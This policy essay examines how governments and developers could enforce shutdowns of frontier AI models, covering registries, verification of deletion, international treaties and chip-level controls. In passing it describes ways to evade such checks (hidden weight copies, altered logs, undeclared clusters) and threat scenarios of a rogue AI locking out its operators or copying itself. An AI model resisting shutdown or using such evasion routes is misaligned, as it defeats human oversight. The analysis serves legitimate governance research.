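| Business customers | Their own use | One model | There are many of them, and they may act slowly |

The developer should normally be the first to act, because it can turn off one model without disrupting the rest of its business. A compute provider that rents out bare machines usually can't see which model is running on them. It can cut the power or close the account, but that might also shut down harmless models and stop the research needed to fix the faulty one. The provider is most useful when the developer refuses to act or has lost control of its own systems.

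AWS was both a compute provider and a distributor in June. It removed the models from sale because Anthropic asked it to, and if Anthropic had refused, Commerce would probably have had to write to AWS separately. An authority could prepare for a refusal by sending each major provider a standby order that takes effect if the developer hasn't confirmed the shutdown by a deadline. The provider would need legal protection from breach-of-contract claims. It also shouldn't have discretion over whether to act, since a company like Amazon both invests in a developer and competes with it.

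The legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield has proposed enforcing shutdowns through rules that bind buyers as well as developers. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O’Reilly (2023), in *It’s Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, called for a simple registration process to give governments basic information about these models. Hadfield (2023), in *Building an Off Switch for AI*, explains how the registry could also work as an off switch. Developers would confidentially disclose facts such as a model's size, training data and test results. It would be illegal to sell, give away or buy the services of an unregistered model, so the government could turn a model off by cancelling its registration.

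Hadfield argues that private companies build frontier models because they expect to sell them, so losing access to the market would remove the reason to invest. The government wouldn't have to police every sale, because buyers' lawyers and compliance departments would do most of the checking. Similar rules already require banks to verify their customers and employers to verify that their workers may legally work. Hadfield adds that deregistration could cut a developer off from banks and financing as well as customers.

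McKernon, Hadfield and colleagues propose that buyers look up a model's unique identifier in a public database, and that developers carry a digital certificate like the ones browsers use to check websites. Large companies that used unregistered models could face fines based on their turnover. The researchers expect this to work best between businesses and see little point in prosecuting every member of the public who uses a chatbot.

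The 2024 report recommends that the registry contain no licensing requirements or mandatory standards, so a dangerous model with complete paperwork would qualify for registration. Hadfield expects the registry to grow into a licensing system over time. Until then, an authority would need a separate legal ground, such as a valid shutdown order, to cancel a registration.

Deregistration also takes away a model's revenue without stopping the computers that run it. A developer could keep using the model internally, and a system that has escaped its operator could run without customers. Buyers can't easily tell which model is answering them, so a dishonest developer could run a deregistered model under the name of a registered one. Deregistration is therefore better as a backup against a developer that ignores an order than as the first response to an emergency. It could work faster if customers'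 software checked the registry every few minutes and refused to connect to a deregistered model, though somebody would have to keep the registry running at all times.

### Proving that the service has stopped

The simplest check is to send the model a request, which anyone with an account can do. 9to5Mac reported that requests to Fable 5 through Anthropic's developer platform returned an error in June. An authority can repeat this test on every platform and in every region within minutes. The test can prove that the public service is closed, but it can't rule out private use.

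The audits, telemetry and inspections that the House bill provides for, together with compute providers' records, answer different questions.

| Evidence | What it can prove | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Company logs | Which requests the recorded systems handled, and when they stopped | Unrecorded systems, and entries that someone has altered |
| Live telemetry | That known systems stay off from hour to hour | Machines outside the feed |
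| Compute providers' records | How many machines the developer used, and how much data left them | Which model was running |
| On-site inspection | What is on the machines that inspectors examine | Everything they don't examine |

Logs are the most detailed evidence, but the developer writes them. A developer can make its logs more trustworthy by sending a hash of the log to an outside body each day. If it later rewrites an entry, that day's log will no longer match its hash. The hashes only protect entries that existed before anyone had a reason to cheat, so the arrangement has to be in place before a shutdown order arrives.

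Compute providers have less reason to lie, but their records are easy to misread. A developer's total computing use might hardly fall after an honest shutdown, because users may move to its other models. After Fable 5 went offline, for example, Claude's apps moved many users to Opus 4.8. The records are more useful for exposing specific contradictions, such as machines that the company reported as idle but that drew full power all weekend. They can also show a very large data transfer just before the order took effect.

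Inspection is good at catching a large violation and bad at catching a small one. Suppose a company has 10,000 servers and secretly runs the model on 1% of them. If inspectors examine 300 servers at random, the chance that they find at least one is about

1 − (1 − 0.01)³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

If the model is on only one server, the same inspection finds it 3% of the time. One server could be enough for a few researchers, though not for a commercial service with millions of users. Inspectors can improve their odds by choosing servers that look suspicious in the other records, and by interviewing the engineers who would have had to set up a secret deployment. Evaluators who already work inside a company, like the METR staff at Anthropic, could do some of this without waiting for an inspection.

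### Why deletion is much harder to prove

A running service uses electricity and answers requests, which outsiders can look for, but a stored copy of the model does neither. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up about a terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive, so inspectors could search every data centre a company owns and still miss a copy kept in somebody's desk.

The company may not know about that copy either. An engineer might have made it for a test two years earlier, or an automatic backup might have sent it to another site. A sworn statement of deletion, like the one the Federal Trade Commission required from Everalbum, therefore proves only what the signer believed, though it does make lying riskier.

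If a developer stores the weights only in encrypted form and keeps the keys in tamper-resistant hardware, destroying the keys makes every encrypted copy useless, including copies nobody can find. However, computers have to decrypt the weights to run the model, and someone with enough access could save an unencrypted copy then. Investigators would therefore want a record of every time a machine received the keys, going back to the end of training.

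Such a history is probably the best evidence of deletion that an authority can get. It can show that the company tracked each copy from its creation and destroyed every copy it tracked, which is good reason to believe, though not proof, that none survives. A regulator that starts tracking copies only on the day of the order has much less evidence. Chips that report what they are running could help catch someone using a surviving copy, but they could not help find one that is stored and not run.

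Locked storage is easier to verify than deletion because inspectors have something to examine. The developer and the authority could each hold half of the key and check from time to time that nobody has opened the files. These checks wouldn't rule out a second copy. But if the authority can't prove deletion anyway, it loses less than it might think by keeping one sealed copy as evidence.

### Keeping users running

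The effect on customers on June 12 depended on how they used the model. 9to5Mac reported that in Claude's own apps, existing Fable 5 sessions ended with an error and new ones opened with the user's default model or Opus 4.8. Companies that had built Fable 5 into their software got errors until they changed the software. When access returned, Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own platforms first and promised to restore it on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry "as quickly as possible".

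Afterwards, lawyers mostly advised having a second model ready. The law firm Steptoe warned against letting anything critical depend on a single tool. Hengesbaugh, in *US government order forces commercial suspension of two frontier AI models*, recommends building in redundancy across several models where feasible, but admits that this may be costly and inefficient. A hospital, for example, would have to test its software on both models and keep testing as each one changed. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) suggests a system that can switch to an alternative immediately. That is sensible for drafting emails, but if a tool recommends drug doses, showing an error message may be safer than silently changing models.

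Some customers can't plan for a shutdown because they don't know that they depend on the model. Bhargava told TechTarget that companies, especially larger ones, don't always know when a supplier has turned on AI functions in its software. Some companies now ask suppliers for contract terms that let the customer stop an AI product. The same contracts could require suppliers to name the models they use and to give customers the same notice of a shutdown that the suppliers themselves receive.

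The notice an authority can give depends on the danger. A permanent retirement after a hearing could come with months of notice. An emergency suspension may allow none, but the developer can still tell customers immediately which models are affected, what they can use instead and when the next update will come.

Exemptions for critical users are harder to get right. *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) reports that roughly 100 security leaders argued that the June order disarmed defenders, while the Chinese company Zhipu AI filled the gap with its model GLM-5.2. Commerce let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again two weeks after the order. An authority could instead list critical users in advance and let them continue under closer monitoring if the danger is misuse by other people. It shouldn't do so if the danger is loss of control, because a model that pursues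 its own goals is no safer when a critical user, such as a hospital, runs it.

Each exemption also makes verification harder. If nobody may use a model, a single answered request proves a violation, but if fifty organisations may use it, inspectors have to work out whether each request came from one of them.

### The shutdown rules for algorithmic trading

The EU already requires shutdown controls for algorithmic trading, where software can do a lot of damage quickly. Under rules that took effect in 2018, a firm must have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue it uses. The firm must be able to tell which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order. Its compliance staff must either have direct access to the kill functionality or be in contact at all times with someone who does.

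The exchanges also have a kill function, which lets them cancel a firm's orders if the firm is technically unable to do so, or after the exchange or a regulator suspends the firm. This is a useful model for the relationship between an AI developer and its compute provider, because the exchange can cancel the orders even when the firm can't or won't.

The rules also require a firm to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading, and to review and test its continuity arrangements every year. An AI developer could run a similar test by turning off a model for ten minutes at a quiet hour, with warning, and then checking which systems kept calling it and which customers' fallbacks failed. This test is also one of the few ways to find a server missing from the developer's list.

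The comparison is limited because cancelling an unexecuted order leaves the firm roughly where it was, while customers lose the use of a model as soon as it stops. The trading rules also don't require anyone to destroy an algorithm or prove that no copy exists. They are a precedent for the first hour of a shutdown, which is the part AI companies could most easily adopt now.

### The off switch as a target

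A mechanism that can stop a widely used model in minutes would attract attackers. A criminal could threaten to use it unless paid a ransom, and a hostile state could turn off the model that its enemy's power companies use just before attacking. The more the economy depends on one model, the more damage this could do. An opinion piece against the House bill, the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), opens with a different failure, in which a rogue AI has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people trying to stop it.

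One reply to the concern that attackers could misuse a shutdown mechanism is that any developer hosting a model can already turn it off, as Anthropic did in June. Attackers who took over the right accounts could already do the same. A shutdown law would require developers to keep the mechanism working and allow an outside authority to order its use. The authority wouldn't need direct control of the mechanism. Under the House bill, it would send an order to the company, whose staff would carry it out. An attacker would have to break into the company or forge a convincing order, and the company could detect most forgeries by calling the authority on a number it already had.

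Developers can also make the switch harder to abuse by requiring two people with separate physical keys to approve a full shutdown, and by keeping those keys off the network the model uses. This would also help the locked-out operators in the Washington Examiner's scenario, particularly if the compute provider could cut the power or the network connection independently. A false shutdown would be disruptive, but the company could restart the model from its saved weights, probably within hours. Deletion can't be reversed this way, so it should never be possible by remote command and should always involve a delay and more than one organisation.

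These precautions don't remove the danger of depending so heavily on one supplier. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers with no attacker involved. The House bill would require the Secretary to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when writing the rules on shutdown capability. For emergency services and power networks, those rules should require a fallback that runs on a different company's model and on different computers, so that an attacker or a mistaken official can't turn off both with a single command.

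## Enforcing a shutdown across borders

A government can enforce a shutdown order fairly easily against a company with staff, offices and servers in its own country. If all of those are abroad, it can only restrict what the company needs from that country, such as internet connections, customers, app stores, cloud contracts and payments. These restrictions can push a model out of that country's market, but they have seldom made a foreign developer turn anything off elsewhere.

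### What one country can do to a foreign developer

Clearview AI, an American company, collected billions of photos of faces from the web and sells a face-search tool to police. Between 2022 and 2024, data-protection regulators in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined it a total of about €90 million and ordered it to stop collecting their residents' photos. Italy, Greece and France also ordered it to delete the photos it already had. France fined it another €5.2 million when it failed to show that it had complied. Clearview had no office in the EU, argued that European law didn't apply to it, and called the Dutch decision unenforceable. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers, saying the company had ignored most of these decisions.

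American courts generally won't collect another government's fines, so the regulators could seize little from Clearview. They had more success with its potential customers. Sweden's regulator fined the Swedish police in 2021 for using the tool, and the Dutch regulator warned Dutch organisations that they could also expect heavy fines for using it. A country can close its own market this way without the developer's cooperation.

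OpenAI had much more to lose in Europe. On March 30, 2023, Italy's data-protection regulator ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy almost immediately. It restored access on April 28, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries, and found that Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days after the block and then recovered. More Italians also used tools to get around blocks. ChatGPT stayed available everywhere else, so the order changed how OpenAI treated data but did not reduce any risk from the model itself.

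The same regulator had less success with the Chinese developer DeepSeek in January 2025. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from the Italian app stores. But the service seems to have remained available on the web, and anyone could download the model's weights. South Korea had more success a few weeks later, when DeepSeek agreed to suspend new downloads there. It resumed them in April, after changing its privacy practices.

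The January 2026 blocks on Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, were a response to a more direct harm. Users were getting Grok to produce sexualised images of real women and children. Indonesia blocked it on January 10, Malaysia a day later, and the Philippines the next week. People could get around the blocks with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. On January 14, xAI said that Grok would no longer edit photos of real people into revealing clothing, and all three countries had restored access by early February. The blocks probably helped push xAI to make the change, but the company was also facing investigations in Britain and California, so it's hard to say how much.

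A government can also put pressure on a developer's suppliers. In July 2025, after the EU imposed sanctions on the Indian oil refiner Nayara Energy, Microsoft cut off the refiner's email and other services in India. It restored them after Nayara sued. A country could similarly tell any cloud company that does business on its territory to stop hosting a model anywhere. This would not affect a developer with its own data centres, and the developer's government might punish suppliers that complied. China has a law that lets its companies sue firms that carry out foreign sanctions against them. In August 2025, President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American companies.

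### When the host country acts alone

Orders from a developer's home country can easily reach too far. The June order against Anthropic cut off users in every country, and no foreign government had a say. American officials could also leave a dangerous model running if most of the harm was happening abroad.

An ally could protect itself by keeping its own working copy of a model it depends on. That would help if the host shut the model down out of spite or by mistake. But if the model really was dangerous, there would be another copy to shut down, held by a government that had obtained it specifically to keep it running. It would be safer for the host to promise allies notice, access to the evidence and a way to object. In an emergency the notice might be only an hour, but that is long enough for a foreign health ministry to warn its hospitals.

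Many countries want more independence than that. At a summit on AI safety in Barbados in November 2026, Prime Minister Mia Mottley said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). More national models would reduce each country's exposure to shutdowns controlled by others, but more governments would have to cooperate in a shutdown.

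### Recognising each other's orders

The least ambitious joint regime is mutual recognition, in which each member agrees to enforce the others' shutdown orders. If a British regulator found a serious fault in a model hosted in Canada, it would send its order and evidence to the Canadian regulator, which would have, say, 72 hours to enforce the order or explain its refusal. The agreement would list acceptable grounds for refusal, for example if the Canadian testers couldn't reproduce the fault or a milder measure would fix it. It would also have to exclude orders about political speech, since China's rules allow regulators to suspend a service over such speech.

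Aviation regulators came close to this informally in 2019. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on March 10, the second crash of the type in five months, China grounded the aircraft on March 11 and the EU on March 12. The United States, where Boeing is based, waited until March 13. Each country also decided for itself when the plane could return, so American airlines could fly it about two years before Chinese ones did. The foreign regulators didn't need American help to keep the planes out of their airspace. With AI, the host country's cooperation matters much more, because a model on American servers can do harm in Europe even if no European customer uses it.

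Mutual recognition also multiplies mistakes. If 20 countries can each trigger a worldwide shutdown, and each has a 1% chance of making a bad order in a given year, the chance of at least one bad order is

1 − (1 − 0.01)²⁰ ≈ 18%.

Requiring two countries to reach the same finding would cut this to about 2%, if their mistakes are independent. The mistakes won't be fully independent if both countries rely on the same test, so the second country should run its own. A reasonable compromise might be to let one country's order trigger a short suspension and require a second finding to extend it.

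### A treaty with an inspecting body

Mutual recognition leaves each government to decide what is dangerous and to report honestly on its own companies. A treaty could instead set common triggers and create an international inspection body. Chinese and Western scientists proposed elements of such a treaty at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Oxford. Their statement (IDAIS, 2023) recommended "red lines" that, if crossed, would require the immediate termination of an AI system, including all copies. It also called for governments to cooperate to maintain the ability to do this. Its proposed registration rules covered open-source copies and derivatives, but the statement didn't specify where the red lines should be or who would decide that a system had crossed one.

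The usual models for an international body to oversee AI shutdowns are the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Neither can force a government to comply. Members declare their materials and facilities, inspectors check the declarations, and the other members decide what to do about a violation. An AI treaty would probably divide the work the same way. The national authority would order the shutdown, the developer would carry it out, and international inspectors would confirm it to the other members.

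The inspection body would have to act much faster than earlier ones. If a team first had to get visas, book flights and negotiate which rooms it can enter, it could arrive after a system had copied itself to another country. The treaty could station inspectors permanently at the largest data centres and set access rules in advance. At smaller sites, the body would have to rely on the host government for the first few days.

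### The agreement drafted by MIRI researchers

The most detailed draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for arguing that superintelligence built with current methods would probably cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt the development of more capable AI, possibly for decades.

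The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need no permission. Further training of existing models would be limited to 10²³ FLOP. These limits are strict enough to rule out training a model like China's DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

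Owners would have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared facilities within 120 days. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take roughly two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so a cheat who stayed under the limit would progress slowly.

Scher and colleagues would also ban research into better training methods, though they agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. If research continued at that pace, after three years a cluster 27 times smaller could train an equally capable model. The 16-chip limit would then have to drop below one chip to give the same protection, and inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers.

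Under the MIRI draft, an executive council, initially just the United States and China, would run the coalition by consensus. Either country could also veto decisions of the technical body that does the daily work. This reflects where the power lies, but it weakens inspections. A challenge inspection of a suspected secret site would need the council's consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council votes within 12 hours to stop it, though no member has ever requested one. The MIRI draft relies instead on American and Chinese spies, who would keep working independently and receive everything the technical body learned.

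A country accused of a violation would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The council could then demand more monitoring, call for sanctions or require the country to give up chips. As a last resort, members could take "Protective Actions", which include sabotage by hacking, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Under the draft, the target should not treat a measured action as a provocation. The threat of such action might deter a small country, but neither China nor the United States seems likely to respond calmly if the other attacks its data centres.

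A country that wanted to leave the agreement would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters. Scher and colleagues point out that North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and that sanctions didn't stop its weapons programme. They suggest that American and Chinese officials could agree to install kill switches in each other's clusters for stronger protection.

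The two governments are unlikely to sign all of this at once, so the draft includes a hypothetical path in stages. They would start with a joint declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure communication lines, make annual confidential disclosures about important systems, and give advance notice of large training runs. They would adopt the full limits only after testing their verification methods on each other. The later stages cover research on making superintelligence safe and, eventually, building it.

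The draft's largest gap as a model for a shutdown regime is that existing AI models could keep running. The technical body could pause a training run that showed worrying abilities, and owners would have to power off chips whose use nobody could verify, but the draft has no procedure for retiring a finished model. Scher and colleagues left out controls on inference because these would be more invasive, and because the models of August 2025 didn't obviously seem able to speed up superintelligence research much by themselves. They warn that governments will have to control inference as well as training once someone has trained a model that can cause a catastrophe just by running. Models have improved a great deal since August 2025, so an agreement made today would probably need controls on inference.

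### Checking on a rival country

Two rival governments would each want to know whether the other's declared data centres are doing what their owners say, and whether it has any undeclared ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes six largely independent "layers" of checks, each meant to work on its own so that a cheat would have to defeat all six.

| Layer | How it would work | State of development | Main weakness |
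|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips log traces of what they ran, for confidential analysis | Some features are already common, but the full system is still research | Each side may distrust the other's suppliers |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Research | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
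| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors rerun samples of the declared work and check that the total explains the power used | Research | Needs computers that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations through protected channels | Ready to use | Accomplices may be few and loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Mostly ready | Some people lie well |
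| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted signals | In use for other purposes | Hard to prove findings to other countries |

Every method in the table that is ready to use depends on people. Baker and colleagues think a cheat could probably get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Eight months earlier, Scher and Thiergart (2024) similarly found in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that most methods needed years of research, but that physical access could often substitute for them. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras as soon as governments let them in.

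Inspectors would have to track the chips to know which buildings to visit. The industry's concentration makes this easier. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of a machine needed to produce them. Chips already sold are harder to find. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100 chips into China.

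Large clusters are both the most dangerous and the easiest to find. A data centre with 10,000 H100s could reach the MIRI draft's 10²⁴ limit in a little over a day, but its buildings and power lines would be visible to satellites. A cluster of 100 would need about four months and could fit in an ordinary office building. The draft's timetable for finding chips has countries registering clusters of 10,000 on the first day, 100 by day 100 and 16 only in the second year. This seems inconsistent with the 120-day deadline in the draft's main text.

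Nearly all of this work is about detecting large training runs, but running a forbidden model takes far fewer chips than training one. Baker and colleagues consider only activities that use thousands of chips for several months. Under the MIRI draft, 16 H100s could stay outside the declared facilities. Their combined 1,280 gigabytes of memory could hold a model with a trillion weights at one byte each. A government that had publicly retired a frontier model could therefore keep a copy running for its spies on a cluster it never had to declare.

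Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting the connections between groups of chips. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than inference does, so the restricted chips could still answer users' requests but couldn't take part in a large training run. This is one of the more promising technical ideas, and it suits a treaty that limits training, but it doesn't help with a shutdown, which must also stop the model from answering requests. For models already in use, Scher and Thiergart recommend close monitoring of the data centre and security strong enough to keep the weights from leaving it. Both measures would have to begin before a government had any reason to hide a copy.

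After a shutdown, international inspectors could confirm that the declared servers had stopped, seal the stored weights under joint control and interview the engineers. A service that still ran the retired model for millions of users would be hard to hide from them, as would a new training run based on it, but they could not guarantee that no copy was running anywhere.

### Controls built into the chips

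Hardware could eventually narrow that gap. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are a proposed design that puts a second, secure processor beside each AI chip inside a tamper-resistant case. The secure processor could report what the chip has been doing and enforce rules on what it does next. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes uses ranging from verifying safety rules at a few data centres to a comprehensive worldwide agreement.

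To enforce a shutdown, the secure processor might block any model on a banned list from loading, although a small change to the weights could get a model past a simple list. Alternatively, each chip might need an operating licence that expired every few weeks unless an international body renewed it. Letting licences lapse would be a powerful tool against a country that refused to comply, but it would stop everything running on the chips, including hospital software. Few countries would accept such licences unless they were sure that a rival couldn't switch off their chips at will.

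Much of Aarne and Petrie's report is therefore about trust. China and the United States would each have reason to suspect a hidden weakness in hardware the other designed. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the two countries could design the hardware together and justify each choice, or put two secure processors in every device, one from each country, and lock the device if their outputs didn't match.

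Inspectors would also have to watch the factories. Aarne and Petrie propose taking apart about one finished device in every 1,000. If someone slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the chance of catching at least one would be

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

For 100 compromised devices it would be about 10%. This sampling is a reasonable defence against secretly training a large model, which takes many chips, but a poor one against theft. A single compromised device may be enough to extract a model's weights, which the thief could then run on older chips without the controls.

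No country has these guarantees in place. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought one version could be ready to retrofit to existing chips after less than two years of design and testing. A year later, the MIRI draft estimated that chip controls secure enough to use between rival states would take two to five years to develop, and reported no significant progress. A treaty signed in the next year or two would have to rely on inspectors and informants, adding hardware as it became ready.

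### Lessons from the ozone and chemical weapons treaties

Countries have agreed to retire dangerous products before, and the most successful case is probably the Montreal Protocol of 1987. It phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and every UN member eventually joined. Members banned imports of these chemicals from non-members in 1990 and exports to them in 1993, so a country that stayed out lost customers and suppliers. Poorer members got about ten extra years to comply and help from a fund that richer members paid into. Members could also grant "essential-use" exemptions when a chemical was necessary for health, safety or the functioning of society and had no adequate substitute. These exemptions kept CFC versions of the most common asthma inhaler on sale in the United States until the end of 2008.

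An AI agreement could copy all three parts. The MIRI draft already has the trade limits, since members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to non-members. Help for poorer countries could come from shared regional pools of chips, which participants at the Barbados summit proposed and which could be open only to members. Essential-use exemptions could let a few hospitals or power companies keep a retired model for a fixed period while they moved to another. As with CFCs, the members, not the supplier, would decide who qualified, and each exemption would lapse unless the members renewed it.

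CFCs were much easier to monitor than AI models, though. Around 2013, someone began making CFC-11 illegally. Scientists noticed in air samples that its concentration was falling too slowly, and traced much of the new pollution to eastern China. Emissions dropped again after the Chinese government cracked down. A model running in secret leaves no such trace in the air for other countries to measure. CFC makers such as DuPont could also sell the replacements, while a country that gives up its most capable model may have nothing as good to replace it.

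The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a closer precedent for inspected destruction. Members had to declare their stockpiles and destroy them with OPCW inspectors present at the plants throughout. The original deadline was 2007. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in July 2023, bringing the total destroyed to more than 72,000 tonnes.

Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention could confirm that declared weapons were destroyed, but they could not be sure that governments had declared everything. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. In April 2017, an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW blamed the Syrian government. AI inspectors would face a harder problem, because hiding chemical weapons takes storage sites, trained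 crews and protective equipment, while a model can be hidden on a single drive. Inspected deletion would still be worth having because it removes the working copies and makes any later use a clear violation, but members should plan as though one copy survived.

### The Paris Call, the UN and the two largest powers

No government has yet agreed to enforce another's shutdown order. The closest recent commitment is the Paris Call, which President Emmanuel Macron hosted on November 9, 2026. According to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers promised to build in reliable ways to halt any models they control, including those still in training or used only by their own staff. This promise is broader than the US House bill, which covers only systems a company makes available to others. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI all signed.

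The companies promised only to have an off switch. The declaration doesn't say who may order them to use it, or when. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the declaration has no shared risk limits and that the French safety group CeSIA criticised it as too weak. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion. The Dutch government lists nine countries as signatories, including France, Canada, Japan and the UK, while Stanciuc counted six.

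In September, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if they were "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied", as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) paraphrased him. At the Barbados summit on November 23, he called on governments to develop a framework with independent oversight within a year. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) says he suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. None of these would create a power to shut down AI systems, but a joint shutdown regime would need the testing in particular, because governments that disagree about how to measure a danger will also disagree about when to act.

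The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reports that the United States rejected international controls at a Security Council meeting on September 23, while China called for shared global governance. China's position is weak evidence that it would let American inspectors into its data centres, because its government risks little by supporting shared governance while the United States refuses it. The US government has preferred to deal with the companies directly. In September, President Trump brought together executives who signed an agreement that The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes as mainly about self-regulation.

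Some of those companies want governments to go further. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reported that at the same Security Council meeting, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with systems for evaluation and verification. Such an agreement could include a first, limited shutdown rule. If two countries' testers independently found that a model gave substantial help with making a biological weapon, its host would have to suspend it until the developer fixed the problem. The United States and China both belong to the treaty that bans biological weapons, and neither gains much from leaving such a model available to terrorists.

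The countries that signed in Paris could also start without the United States or China by recognising each other's orders and sharing test results. Each would have direct authority over developers based in its territory, such as Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada. Together they could close several markets at once to an American or Chinese model, which would cost its developer far more than a block in Italy alone.

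## Copies the developer does not control

A shutdown order must be carried out by someone who can stop the model, which for a hosted model is its developer. The order fails once other people hold the weights or the system runs on computers its owner can't reach. A government's remaining options depend on how the copies got out.

| How the copies got out | Who has them | What an order to the developer still achieves | Who else can act |
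|---|---|---|---|
| The developer published the weights | Anyone who downloaded them | Ends the official download and the developer's own service | Hosting sites, compute providers, large users |
| Someone stole or leaked the weights | A thief, or the public if the thief posts them | Preserves evidence | Police, intelligence agencies, software companies that can fix the flaws the model might exploit |
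| The system copied itself | Nobody is in charge of them | Stops the copies the developer still runs | Compute providers and network operators, under an emergency authority |

### Removed models that stayed available

Developers and hosting sites have withdrawn open-weight models, with little effect on the copies. In June 2022, the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher published GPT-4chan, a language model he had trained on a forum known for racist posts. Hugging Face soon disabled the download, but people kept sharing the model through the Internet Archive and BitTorrent, which lets users pass files directly to each other.

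In April 2024, a Microsoft team published WizardLM-2 and withdrew it within about a day, saying it had forgotten to test the model for toxic output. Users who had already downloaded it put copies back on Hugging Face, and several companies sold access to it. They were probably within their rights, because Microsoft's licence let anyone redistribute the model. A few months later, the company Runway deleted its Hugging Face page for the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, and volunteers put up a mirror on the same site.

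None of these removals was legally binding. A government could order the big hosting sites to delete re-uploads as well, and could override the licence for copies already in circulation. That would make a model much harder for casual users to find. But BitTorrent has no operator to receive an order, and a site that searches for exact copies will miss slightly altered ones.

### What a government can still do about open weights

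Authorities can do more about the computers that run a model than about copies of its files. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, has about 1.1 trillion weights. At one byte each, holding them in memory takes at least 14 of Nvidia's H100 chips, so most people who want to use a model that size have to rent the hardware or buy access from a company that runs it. Duties on compute providers would reach many of those users. This advantage fades with time, though. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year.

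A government can also ban commercial use of these copies. The nearest American example concerns reliance on Chinese technology rather than dangerous models. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) cites an Axios report that the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI laboratories on its Entity List in 2025. It had not done so as of October 2026, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). The list mainly restricts what Americans may send to a listed company, so it would be an awkward way to stop Americans from running files they already have. A shutdown law would need to explicitly ban using the model in a business.

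Pressure on large users is milder. In November, Reuters reported that officials were considering a rule requiring American companies to disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) gives the example of Airbnb, whose customer-service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. With these disclosures, an authority would also know whom to warn if it found a fault in one of the models.

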